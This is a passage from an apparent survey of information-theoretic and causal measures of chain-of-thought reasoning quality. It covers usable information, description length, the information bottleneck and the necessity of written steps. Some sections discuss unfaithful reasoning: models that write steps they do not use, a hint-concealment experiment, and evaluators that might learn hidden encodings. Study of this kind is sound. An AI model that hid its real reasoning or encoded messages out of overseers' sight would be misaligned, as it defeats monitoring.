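3. The final evaluator trains on all the versions, with the original correct answers, and with a penalty that favours predictors which work equally well on each version. Leaked words point to the wrong answer in some versions, so the evaluator learns to disregard them.

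The score is then the usual difference between the answer's log-probability with the question and rationale and its log-probability with the question alone. The StrategyQA results show what each method does with a restated answer:

| Rationale | Plain V-information | *REV* | *RORA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.121 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts, then the answer | 0.673 | 0.145 | 0.119 |
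| Question and answer as a statement | 0.505 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.673 | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The plain conditional measure assigns the bare answer a score of 0.673. If the unit is the nat, as the training loss suggests, that is nearly the maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for a reader who starts with no idea whether the statement is true. Under *RORA*, adding the answer to the facts hardly changes the score. *RORA*'s scores for single rationales from four language models correlated with human ratings at 0.36, compared with 0.05 for *REV*.

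On ECQA, both methods scored the bare answer near zero, well below the human rationales. *REV* gave the bare answer −0.010 and the human rationales 0.284, while *RORA* gave them 0.025 and 1.30. Each question has five options, and the evaluators don't see them, so a statement that contains the answer doesn't make it obvious which words are the answer. *REV*'s weakness therefore depends on the format of the task.

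Someone still has to decide how aggressively *RORA* should remove leaks. Setting the penalty above about 100 pushed the scores of good and bad rationales alike towards zero. It is also unclear how well the method would work on long mathematical reasoning. The detector looks for words that predict answers across a whole dataset, such as "True", but a number like 4042 may be the answer to only one question. In "3760 + 282 = 4042", the last number is also both a leak and the result of the final step.

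### Scoring one step at a time

A single score for a whole reasoning text doesn't show which steps are useful. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) measures how much information each step adds about the model's own final answer, given the steps before it. A chain's informativeness is the lowest gain among its steps. Correctness is scored separately, with models that check whether conclusions follow from premises and whether steps contradict each other.

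The informativeness score was tested on science explanations from the Entailment Bank dataset, after errors were inserted. Its correlation with the presence of an error, measured by Somers' D (a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1), was 0.66 for a repeated step, 0.68 for a paraphrased one and 0.67 for an irrelevant sentence. The best older metrics scored 0.83, 0.64 and 0.54 respectively. Every step had a positive gain in 72.7% of the untouched human-written chains, so more than a quarter of these good chains had at least one step that seemed to contribute nothing. Among chains with an uninformative step, 35–39% had a positive gain at every step.

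Choosing among 20 sampled chains by informativeness raised a small model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 17.3% to 18.7%. Adding the correctness score brought it to 20.5%.

The effect of a restated answer on this score depends on where it appears. Suppose a reader starts at probability 0.1, each of three steps of working doubles it, and stating the answer raises it to 1:

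| Text | Gains, in nats | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps of working | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 2.08 | 0.69 |
| Three steps, then the answer | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69, 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| The answer, then three steps | 2.30, 0, 0, 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| The answer alone | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The minimum detects the text that gives its answer first and explains later. But it gives the best score to the text with no explanation, and a model trained on informativeness alone could learn to leave the explanation out.

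### Locating a model's mistakes

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use a similar gain to find the step where reasoning goes wrong, but compute it for the correct answer, A*, instead of the model's own answer. They train a supervisor model to predict A* from the reasoning up to each step. The gain is the drop in the supervisor's average loss when its input includes one more step.

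Their theorem concerns a model that reaches an operation it did not learn in training. Under two assumptions, that step and all later ones add zero information about A*. The first is that, given the state before the mistake, the result of a wrong operation carries no information about the result of the right one. The second is that a model faced with an unfamiliar task carries out some combination of tasks it did learn. The first assumption is strong, because someone who forgets to carry a 1 in long addition still gets most of the digits right, and those digits carry information about the correct sum.

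In one experiment, Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, received two numbers x and y below 100,000 and had to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y:

| Step | Model's accuracy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 80% | 0.67 |
| 2y | 98% | 0.24 |
| 3x + 2y | 42% | 0.027 |

The low gain correctly points to the addition. An outcome reward model, which predicts from a partial text whether the final answer will be right, gave 0.24 at every step. It had apparently learned which pairs of numbers lead to failure, so reading the steps didn't change its prediction. In an artificial task where the third of five steps failed for certain inputs, Ton and colleagues' method classified steps with 96% accuracy, and the outcome reward model with 77%.

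These are good results, but they estimate V-information, while the quantity in Ton and colleagues' theorem is mutual information. The prompt already determines 3x + 2y, so even correct steps add no information for an ideal reader. The gain of 0.67 is possible only because the supervisor can't reliably do the arithmetic. This also makes a low gain ambiguous. If the supervisor could add, it would already get the answer from 3x and 2y, so a correct third step would score zero.

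The gain does not measure correctness either. In PRM800K, a dataset where people labelled the steps of GPT-4 solutions to mathematics problems, correct steps had an average gain of 0.168, incorrect steps 0.058 and neutral steps −0.011. Incorrect steps thus helped the supervisor more than neutral ones on average. On a balanced sample, the gain separated correct from incorrect steps with 74% accuracy, compared with 69% for the outcome model. The formula also gives full credit to any step that states the correct answer, whether or not any reasoning led to it.

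Scoring steps in order also makes credit depend on that order. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) uses the same sum, 3x + 2y, to illustrate synergy, which is information that two steps provide only together. It separates synergy from redundant information, which both steps contain, and from information unique to one step. The XOR problem, where the first bit gets no credit, is an extreme case of synergy.

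### Reasoning models

Ton and colleagues argue that their measure also suits models that explore, backtrack and correct themselves, because dead ends will have low gains and corrections positive ones. That may be true on average, but some low-gain steps are necessary. Suppose a reader knows that the smaller prime factor of 8051 is one of the 24 primes below 90 and considers them equally likely. If a model tries them in order, ruling out 2 has a gain of ln(24/23) = 0.04 nats. By the time it reaches 83, only 83 and 89 remain, and the successful division has a gain of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. The failed divisions mostly have small gains, but together they supply most of the information.

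The issue matters more now that researchers use these gains in training. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes low-value steps to shorten reasoning. In a sample of 50,000 steps, a large fraction of the original model's steps had gains near or below zero, and training shifted the distribution clearly upwards. The shift shows that the penalty worked as intended, but not whether the missing steps were padding or parts of a search.

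Other recent versions change the quantity in ways that affect what it means. *Think or Not?* (2025) asks the reasoning model itself for its answer probabilities after each step and measures how much their entropy falls. It also defines a separate gain towards the correct answer. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) shows why the two can disagree. A model starts at 50–50 between a right and a wrong answer, and its first token moves it to 90% confidence in one or the other, with equal chances. Its entropy always falls, from 1 bit to 0.469. But the expected gain towards the right answer is

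½ ln(0.9/0.5) + ½ ln(0.1/0.5) = −0.51 nats

Falling entropy therefore shows that the model is making up its mind, and says nothing by itself about whether it is approaching the truth.

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) compares reasoning across domains by how much each step lowers the correct answer's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on average. If each fall is a simple difference, the intermediate values cancel, and the average depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. Splitting the same text into twice as many steps would then halve its score. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates models that reason about audio, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the reader and passes each change in perplexity through a function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A part of the reasoning that leaves the perplexity unchanged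 gets 0.5 and a missing part gets 0, so filler scores higher than leaving the part out.

### Does the choice of reader make the score arbitrary?

The main objection to all these metrics is that the result depends on the chosen family of predictors. For the same human-written StrategyQA facts, *RORA* gave 0.115 with T5-base as the evaluator and 0.381 with DeBERTa, another language model. *REV* gave different values with four evaluators, although the ranking of the sources stayed the same. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes more generally that usable information depends on the predictor's built-in biases and expressive power as well as on the data.

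A stronger reader doesn't simply give a higher or lower score. Enlarging the family can only reduce each V-entropy, but the gain is a difference between two of them and can move either way. Take 47 × 86 again, with two possible texts and four readers, and assume that any reader who can't solve the problem is left with 100 candidates:

| What the reader can do | Gain from "47 × 80 + 47 × 6" | Gain from "3760 + 282" |
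|---|---|---|
| Neither add nor multiply | 0 | 0 |
| Add | 0 | 6.64 |
| Add, and multiply by a single digit | 6.64 | 6.64 |
| Multiply any two-digit numbers | 0 | 0 |

The third reader can carry out the smaller multiplications but wouldn't think of splitting up 86. The texts don't help the weakest reader, who can't follow them, or the strongest, who doesn't need them.

The usual reply is that any explanation depends on its reader. A proof that enlightens a graduate student may be useless to a child and tedious to a specialist, but this does not make its value arbitrary. Xu and colleagues describe the explicit choice of family "as a feature instead of a bug", since anyone can inspect the assumptions. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". There is also evidence that current models differ as readers. *Reasoning that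 Travels* (2026) passed reasoning from one model to another and found that, on the broad knowledge test MMLU-Pro, success depended more on the receiving model's own competence. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, success depended on partial answers in the text as well as on whether the text gave the complete answer.

The reply seems to justify measuring information relative to a reader, provided that the reader is the one we care about. In practice, the evaluator is usually a small language model standing in for a person, and only comparisons with people can justify that substitution. *RORA*'s correlation of 0.36 with human ratings is better than earlier results but still modest. Fine-tuning can also teach an evaluator conventions that no person knows, including hidden encodings. When the reader is the reasoning model itself, as in *Think or Not?*, the gain measures how much the text helps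 that model predict its own answer, even if no person could follow the text.

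## Simplicity: how cheaply the reasoning can be described

Usable information measures how much a text helps a particular reader, but most versions of it score a bare answer at least as high as full working. Penalizing complexity might fix this, since an explanation would then have to be simple as well as informative. This requires a way to measure simplicity. The main candidates are token count, entropy, code length under a probability model and Kolmogorov complexity, which often rank the same two texts differently.

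### Tokens, entropy and code length

Counting tokens is the easiest way to measure simplicity, and it suits anyone who pays by the token, but it makes the strong assumption that all tokens are equally probable. *Reasoning as Compression* proves that a penalty proportional to length equals a code length under a model that makes this assumption. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token adds ln 100,000 ≈ 11.5 nats, whether it finishes a stock phrase or gives the result of a calculation.

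*Shorthand for Thought* (2026) measured how predictable each token is across a large corpus of reasoning texts. Stock phrases were almost completely predictable once they had begun, while the other tokens had much higher entropy. The paper's method adds common phrases to the vocabulary as single "supertokens", so the same text can be encoded in fewer tokens.

Entropy accounts for predictability, but it is an average, so it can't be used to compare two particular texts. A model that wrote the same 5,000-word essay in reply to every question would have an entropy H(R) of 0.

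The code length −log q(R) assigns a number to each text R under a chosen model q. Suppose, for illustration, that the predictable phrase "let me work through this step by step" takes 3 nats for its first word and 0.05 for each of the other seven, or 3.35 in total, while the less predictable number 340 takes 5 nats. If each word is one token, and so is the number, the phrase is eight times as long as the number but has a shorter code length. Predictable padding therefore adds little to code length. That seems right if simplicity depends on how much a reader has to take in, but wrong if it depends on how long they spend reading.

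A code length also depends on q, and a poor q gives no shorter code to strings with obvious patterns. If q models fair coin tosses, 0101010101 and 1001011100 both take 10 bits, although the first is more regular.

### The shortest program

Kolmogorov complexity allows for every pattern that a computer could exploit. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

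K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. In the conditional form K(x | y), the program also receives y as input. A very short program can output "01" repeated a million times. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself.

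Switching to a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. The constant hardly matters for long strings, but it might matter for reasoning, because a three-digit answer contains only about 10 bits and a program that translates one programming language into another can easily be thousands of bits long.

Any computable probability model puts an upper limit on K:

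K(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + K(q) + constant

K(q) is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself. A language model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits, so the limit is only useful if both sender and receiver already have the model. *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws* (Wan, 2025) describes a known way to avoid this requirement, in which both parties start from the same untrained network and update it identically after every token. The sender then transmits the training program and the encoded text, but no parameters.

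No program can compute K for every string. Suppose one could, and it was 10,000 bits long. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first whose K exceeds a million. Such a string must exist, since there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits. But the new program would be perhaps 11,000 bits long, which contradicts the string's K being over a million.

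A program can still approach K from above by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. Wan proves that some transformer could in principle produce estimates that converge on the conditional complexity this way. But nobody could tell in general when an estimate had reached the true value, because a shorter program that was still running might later print x.

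### A limit on computing time

K also ignores how long the shortest program takes to run. Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi (2008), in *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences*, define a version with a time limit, written here as K^t:

K^t(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x within t(|x|) steps }

The limit depends on the length of the output, so a program that prints a longer text gets more time.

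Adding a time limit can make a string's shortest description much longer. Some strings of n bits have descriptions of at most k₀ log n bits, for some constant k₀. Daylight and colleagues prove that for any computable time limit and large enough n, a constant fraction of these strings can hardly be shortened within the limit. For such a string of a million bits, with k₀ = 2, the shortest description would grow from about 40 bits to nearly a million. To construct these strings, they run every shorter program up to the limit and choose a string that none of them printed. This procedure is a short description of the string, but it takes far longer to run than the limit allows.

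Unlike K, K^t can be computed by brute force, by running every program up to about the length of the string and stopping each one at the time limit. However, for a 100-bit string, this means trying about 10³⁰ programs.

Computer scientists widely believe that no fast method for computing K^t exists, and Liu and Pass (2020) connect this belief to cryptography in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but private-key encryption and digital signatures are impossible without them. Liu and Pass show that, for every polynomial time limit t(n) ≥ (1 + ε)n with ε > 0, one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is "mildly hard on average". This means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least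 a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough.

One half of the proof builds a candidate one-way function. The function takes a length ℓ and a string of program code, runs the first ℓ bits of the code for t steps, and returns ℓ and the output. Reversing it means finding a program of length ℓ that prints a given string within t steps. Anyone who could do that could try ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the first length that worked would be the string's K^t.

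The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do and which stretch a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. The generator's output always has a short description (the generator plus the seed), while a truly random string almost never has one, so a fast method for computing K^t would tell the two apart. The full proof also covers methods that are sometimes wrong.

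Approximating the description length is also hard. For a random n-bit string, guessing n is nearly always correct to within a multiple of log n, and an efficient algorithm that succeeded even slightly more often would break one-way functions.

If one-way functions exist, no efficient method computes K^t for strings in general, so anyone who wants to use K^t to judge reasoning needs a substitute they can compute. An efficient method might still work well on ordinary English, because the theorem concerns random strings and reasoning texts are far from random.

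### The cost of the text plus the cost of the answer

With these definitions, the criterion for a simple and informative explanation is that the following sum should be small:

K^t(R | Q) + K^t(A | R)

The first term is the description length of the reasoning text given the question, and the second is the description length of the answer given the reasoning text. Both are measured under a limit on computation.

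The idea comes from the minimum description length principle, which the statistician Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. In the standard two-part code, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) sets it out, a sender first describes a model θ and then the data as encoded with that model:

min over θ of [ L(θ) − log Q_θ(data) ]

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) applies a similar sum to a program that searches for logical rules, and calls the rule and the encoded examples together an "explanation". A complicated rule is justified only if it shortens the description of the examples by more than the rule's own length.

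In statistics, one hypothesis usually covers many examples, so a hypothesis that memorises them needs a long description. Wan points out that a model which contains its data has almost nothing left to describe but is itself very large. A reasoning text has only one answer to explain, so a text that only states that answer is very short. The penalty for a bare answer therefore has to come from the limit on computation.

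The example question is 17 × 24. The description lengths below are invented and assume that an instruction has already determined what kind of text the model will write.

| Reasoning text | Text given question | Answer given text | Total, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "408" | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "17 × 24" | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 |
| "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408" | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Six nats is equivalent to the model guessing among about 400 equally likely numbers (e⁶ ≈ 403). The model makes that guess while writing the text if the text is the bare answer, but only when writing the answer if the text is the copy. If the sender also had to specify which of the three kinds of text was coming, every total would rise by ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats, but their order would stay the same.

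The written-out steps also contain 408, but at the end, where it takes few nats to encode. Suppose the layout takes 1 nat, because there are several ways to set out the multiplication. The number 340 might then take 0.2, 68 might take 0.1, and 408 another 0.2, because by then the model only has to add two numbers already written. No single token requires much computation. Wan and Viteri and colleagues make the same point about reasoning in general, that intermediate tokens give a model more steps of computation than it gets from reading the question.

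Without the limit, 408 follows from the question with certainty. The bare answer then costs 0, the copy 0.1, and the steps 1, all of it for the layout. All three are cheap, and the two that explain nothing are the cheapest. The same is true of any problem. Running a program that produces R from Q, followed by one that produces A from R, produces A from Q, so up to a constant

K(A | Q) ≤ K(R | Q) + K(A | R)

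The bare answer and the copy both reach this minimum. Without a limit on computation, no reasoning text can do better than either.

A model that can multiply without writing out the steps has the same effect. If it gives 408 a probability of 0.9 straight after the question, the bare answer takes only 0.1 nats to encode, which is again a shorter description than the steps. This is already realistic for easier sums, such as 36 + 59, which Claude 3.5 Haiku added internally. Written working does better on this criterion only where the model needs it, so fewer problems will qualify as models learn to compute more without writing.

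The time limit in the mathematical definition is also far too coarse for this example, because any realistic polynomial limit leaves ample time to multiply two small numbers. In practice people replace K^t with the code lengths of a language model, −log p(R | Q) and −log p(A | R), where the limit comes from the fixed amount of computation the model does per token. Viteri and colleagues interpret their training loss as a sum of such code lengths. They compute the code length of the reasoning text with a frozen reference model, a copy of the model that isn't trained with this loss, and its probabilities serve as a prior over reasoning texts.

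This substitute is reasonable but has drawbacks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are "universal" two-part codes, which compress any dataset as well as any other two-part code, up to a constant that doesn't depend on the data. The constant is negligible for a large dataset, but for a single text it could be larger than the quantity being measured, so the guarantee is of little use here. The paper also constructs a description-length objective for transformers that can be computed and trained on, but reports that standard training methods failed to find the simple solutions the objective favours.

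Part of the first quantity also has nothing to do with the argument. In the example, 1 of the 1.5 nats comes from the choice of layout. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* tries to separate structure from unpredictable detail in datasets. It defines "epiplexity" as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data under a limit on computation. This excludes the information in the data that remains unpredictable. A single reasoning text is probably too short to separate this way.

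More importantly, like sufficiency and completeness, the sum does not depend on how the model reached its answer. If a hint in the prompt revealed the answer, 408, and the model then wrote the three steps to fit it, the total would still be 1.6 nats.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000, also trades simplicity against informativeness, but its score, I(R; A) − β I(Q; R), measures simplicity differently. A copy of the question adds almost nothing to the two-part sum, because the receiver already has the question, whereas the bottleneck penalizes all the information the copy carries about the question. If the two factors in the multiplication problem can be any two-digit numbers, there are 8,100 equally likely questions, so a copy carries ln 8,100 ≈ 9 nats. The written-out steps also carry 9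 nats, because they identify both factors. The bare answer carries less, because different pairs of factors can have the same product, and it therefore scores best under the bottleneck.

*Reasoning as Compression* objects to the standard form for another reason: a transformer can still see the question when it answers. The paper therefore uses a conditional version:

I(A; R | Q) − β I(Q; R)

A text now gets credit only for what it adds to the question. For a limited predictor, the copy gets no credit and still incurs its penalty of 9β. The bare answer remains a problem in theory, but it is less of a problem in training, because a model that can't multiply without writing out steps will rarely write the correct bare answer and so will rarely be rewarded for it.

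Computing I(Q; R) requires the overall probability of a text across all questions, which nobody can calculate. The paper replaces it with the probability q(R) under a frozen base model that does not see the question. This gives an upper bound:

I(Q; R) ≤ E[−log q(R)] − H(R | Q)

The bound is too high by the KL divergence between the overall distribution of texts the trained model writes and that of the frozen model, so it is loosest when the trained model's style differs most from the frozen model's. The training reward penalizes only the code length −log q(R).

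With the milder of two penalties, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 1.5 points, and its texts became about 24% shorter. A rival method that penalizes length lost 13.8 points on one of those benchmarks, a set of 2024 competition problems. These results support penalizing surprise instead of length if the aim is to shorten the texts while preserving accuracy. Using a larger frozen model to supply the probabilities compressed the texts more than using a smaller one, so the measured "simplicity" depends on the choice of that model. The experiments did not test whether the shorter texts were better explanations.

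### How short can an explanation be?

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026), in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, measured how quickly explanations become less useful as they get shorter. Seven language models answered the 2,590 four-option science questions in ARC-Challenge and explained their answers. The researchers then asked each model to rewrite its explanations with 10% to 90% fewer words. A small fixed model, Qwen3 1.7B, received the question, the options and one of the explanations, and chose an answer. To keep the explanations from leaking the answer, the researchers masked option letters and any option text copied word for word.

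| Explanation given to the small model | Its accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.2% |
| Full length, from any of the seven models | 85.0–90.7% |
| 90% shorter, from DeepSeek V3.1 or GPT-4o-mini | above 84% |
| 90% shorter, from Llama 4 Scout or Mistral Small 3.1 | below 75% |

At the most severe cut, the best explanations kept about two-thirds of the improvement over no explanation, while the worst kept little of it. Zahedzadeh and Bahrak conclude that many reasoning texts contain redundant steps. That is plausible for these questions, but the small model could already answer most of them alone. Cutting a 50-word explanation by 90% also leaves only five words. Those words may preserve the key step or paraphrase the answer, and the masking would not catch a paraphrase.

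The study also reports the average probability that the small model gave to the correct option, its measure of sufficiency. I would not rely on the baseline for that measure, though the problem doesn't affect the accuracy figures. On Persian questions with no explanation, accuracy was 47.85% and the average probability was 72.82%. A model that picks the wrong option can't have given the correct one more than 50%, so the average could not exceed 73.9%. To get so close to that maximum, the model would have to be nearly certain on every question it got right and give the correct option nearly 50% on every question it got wrong.

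### Steps that do not lead to the answer

Cutting a text to a word limit doesn't show which parts were unnecessary. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, try to find those parts by comparing the content of a text with how the model's predictions depend on it. First, a capable language model builds a graph of the text by identifying, for each step, a minimal set of earlier steps from which that step follows, called its semantic support. Steps that don't connect to the answer through this graph are off the path.

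They then measure how much each step, and the answer, depends on what came before. Write R₁ to Rₙ for the steps. The total dependence is

D = Σ I(Rᵢ; R₁ … Rᵢ₋₁ | Q) + I(A; R₁ … Rₙ | Q)

D splits into four parts, according to whether the dependence belongs to something on the path or to an off-path step, and whether it comes from the semantic support or from other earlier steps. The paper uses the off-path share of D to measure inefficiency and the share from outside the semantic support to measure unfaithfulness.

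In the multiplication example, the two partial products are the support for the step 340 + 68 = 408. If the text also noted that 24 is 8 × 3 but never used this fact, the remark would be off the path. If that remark made 408 more predictable, the extra dependence would count as unfaithful.

To test the inefficiency measure, Liu and colleagues gave models different instructions. These are the averages for Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the mathematics problems in the MATH dataset:

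| Instruction | Off-path share of dependence | Tokens in off-path steps | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 140 | 601 |
| Avoid redundant reasoning | 17.7% | 63 | 481 |
| Elaborate on off-path steps | 48.5% | 375 | 968 |

The measure changes in the expected direction, and it differs from a token count. Without an instruction, off-path steps had 23% of the tokens but 36% of the dependence. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the instruction to elaborate almost doubled the tokens in off-path steps, from 106 to 208, but their share of the dependence rose only from 55.3% to 57.6%.

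Removing the off-path steps and generating the answer again changed accuracy by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. Inefficiency was not consistently related to correctness. So the model doesn't seem to need these steps to get the answer, at least once the rest of the text exists. They may still have helped it find the remaining steps, because an abandoned attempt can show which approach to try next. The definition also counts a final check, such as 408 ÷ 24 = 17, as inefficient. The check depends heavily on earlier steps and does not lead to the answer, but many readers would want it.

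The unfaithfulness measure is narrower than its name suggests, because it covers dependence among the written steps but leaves out the direct route from Q to A. Liu and colleagues gave the model a hint that an expert agreed with its original answer, and instructed it not to mention the hint. The share of the answer's dependence that came from outside its support rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH, and by similar amounts on the other two datasets. An increase was expected, but the effect is indirect, because every term in D is conditional on the question, and the hint is part of the question.

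All of this depends on the graph, in which a language model determines what follows from what. Liu and colleagues report that their conclusions held when different models drew the graph, but they list the reliance on a highly capable model as a limitation.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has no connection with the ARC-Challenge questions, uses a two-part sum to judge explanations of what happens inside a network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives it as

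total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both parts are in bits. The first counts how many things had to be true of the network for the explanation to fit, and the second measures how improbable the behaviour is given the explanation.

ARC works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The following explanations account for more and more of this:

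| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates do too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time, so noticing the last gate reduces the surprise to log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits per input. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and reduces the total surprise by about the same amount, so it barely helps by itself. But combined with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it implies that the bottom half of the circuit computes the opposite of the top half. One of the two must be TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

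Here the explanation covers 256 outputs, so its length is spread over all of them, as in ordinary statistics. It also has to describe the actual circuit. "The output is always TRUE" would be a far shorter description of the 256 results, but it would not explain why this circuit produces them. Because surprise accounting requires an explanation of the mechanism, it excludes the equivalent of a bare answer without needing a limit on computation. According to ARC, a lookup table can still be a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total. That seems right for memorised facts, where there may be no further reason why the network gives a particular answer.

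The bit counts depend on a "reference class", a set of circuits that could have occurred and their probabilities. Noticing an OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC assumes that every two-input gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. If all 16 possible two-input gates were equally likely, it would take 4 bits. In replies to readers, the post's author accepted that the choice of reference class was somewhat arbitrary and was an obstacle to a formal theory. A paper then in preparation explored the question but did not resolve it. The bit count of a reasoning text has a similar weakness, since it depends on which frozen model supplies the probabilities. But that model is at least a specific program that other people can run.

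## Whether the model uses the reasoning it writes

Suppose two models answer every multiplication problem correctly and write the same steps before each answer. For 17 × 24, both write 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408. The first model always copies its answer from the last step, while the second multiplies the numbers internally and would give the same answer whatever it had written. Their transcripts are identical, and H(A | R) and I(Q; A | R) are 0 for both. The text is therefore sufficient and complete in both cases, even though the second model never uses it.

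Changing the written reasoning shows which of the two models uses it. If someone replaces the written 408 with 418 and leaves the question alone, the first model answers 418 and the second still answers 408. **Necessity** is this dependence of the answer on the text, and Jia and colleagues define it as a causal property because changing the text reveals it.

### Setting the text by hand

In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, do(R = r′) means that someone has set the reasoning text to r′ instead of letting the model write its own. For a question q, the text r is necessary, relative to the replacement r′, if the swap changes the probabilities of the answers:

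p(A | q, do(R = r′)) ≠ p(A | q, do(R = r))

Interventions like this are often expensive or impossible in medicine and economics. With a language model, a researcher only has to paste r′ after the question and run the model. The probabilities of the answers depend only on the tokens in the input, so no hidden factor can affect both the pasted text and the answer. A model that never makes a mistake never writes 418 after this question, so its transcripts don't show what it would do after writing 418.

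The result also depends on what replaces the reasoning text. Suppose a model can multiply internally but copies the product from its text whenever it appears there. If the text is deleted, the model still answers 408, but if the written product is changed to 418, it answers 418. The text is unnecessary by the first test and necessary by the second, so a claim of necessity is incomplete unless it includes the replacement used.

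### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl also defined measures of degree. Write A_r for the answer the model would give with the text r, and y for the answer of interest:

- Probability of necessity: PN = P(A_r′ ≠ y | A_r = y)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(A_r = y | A_r′ ≠ y)
- Probability of both: PNS = P(A_r = y and A_r′ ≠ y)

PN is the chance that, where the original text produced the answer, the replacement would not have produced it. PS is the chance that, where the replacement failed to produce the answer, the original text would have produced it. PS differs from sufficiency in the sense of a low H(A | R), which doesn't involve changing the text.

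Suppose a model answers y in 90% of runs with r and in 30% of runs with r′. These rates don't determine PNS, because each run uses only one of the texts. If r′ leads to y only in cases where r would too, PNS is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If r′ also leads to y in the 10% of cases where r would not, PNS is 0.7. PN is therefore between 0.67 and 0.78, and PS between 0.86 and 1.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, apply these probabilities to single reasoning steps, with the correct answer as y. They replace a step and let a model regenerate everything after it, since the later steps would otherwise still contain the original step's result. To estimate PNS from success rates, they need two assumptions:

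1. **Exogeneity.** Each step depends only on the question and the earlier steps. This is true of ordinary text generation almost by construction.
2. **Monotonicity.** Replacing a step with an incorrect one never turns a wrong final answer into a right one.

PNS is then the difference between the two success rates, or 0.6 in the example. Monotonicity is not always realistic, because two mistakes can cancel out. If a model has written 350 for 17 × 20, a second error that turns 68 into 58 restores the correct total. Yu and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't need monotonicity. If the original text always leads to the correct answer, the first event in PNS is certain, so PNS = 1 − P(A_r′ = y).

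The procedure relies on this second version, but it counts a text as fully sufficient after a single correct answer, so a text that works in 60% of runs could easily pass. The procedure then generates several continuations without the step being tested, and another model scores how sound each one is. If the average score is high, the procedure deletes the step.

The replacement also differs from the one in the definition, which uses an incorrect step. The instructions ask for a continuation that avoids repeating the original, and that continuation may be a valid alternative. A model that can't start with 17 × 20 = 340 might start with 10 × 24 = 240 and still reach 408. The first step would then get a low score, although the model used it in the original run, because the score measures whether the model can solve the problem another way.

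The procedure shortens texts well. On GSM8K, it cut the texts of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The rise is hard to interpret because the procedure has access to the correct answers. The researchers also fine-tuned smaller models on 1,229 shortened texts. This cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's steps on MATH-500 from 77 to 33 and raised its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.2%. Fine-tuning the same model on the unshortened texts gave 81.6% accuracy with 55 steps, but two other models were more accurate when fine-tuned on the shortened texts.

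For faithfulness, y should be the model's own answer, right or wrong. Otherwise a step that leads the model to a mistake can't count as necessary.

### How a model learns to skip its own steps

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on a task with one written step. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so numbers wrap around after 96:

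2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

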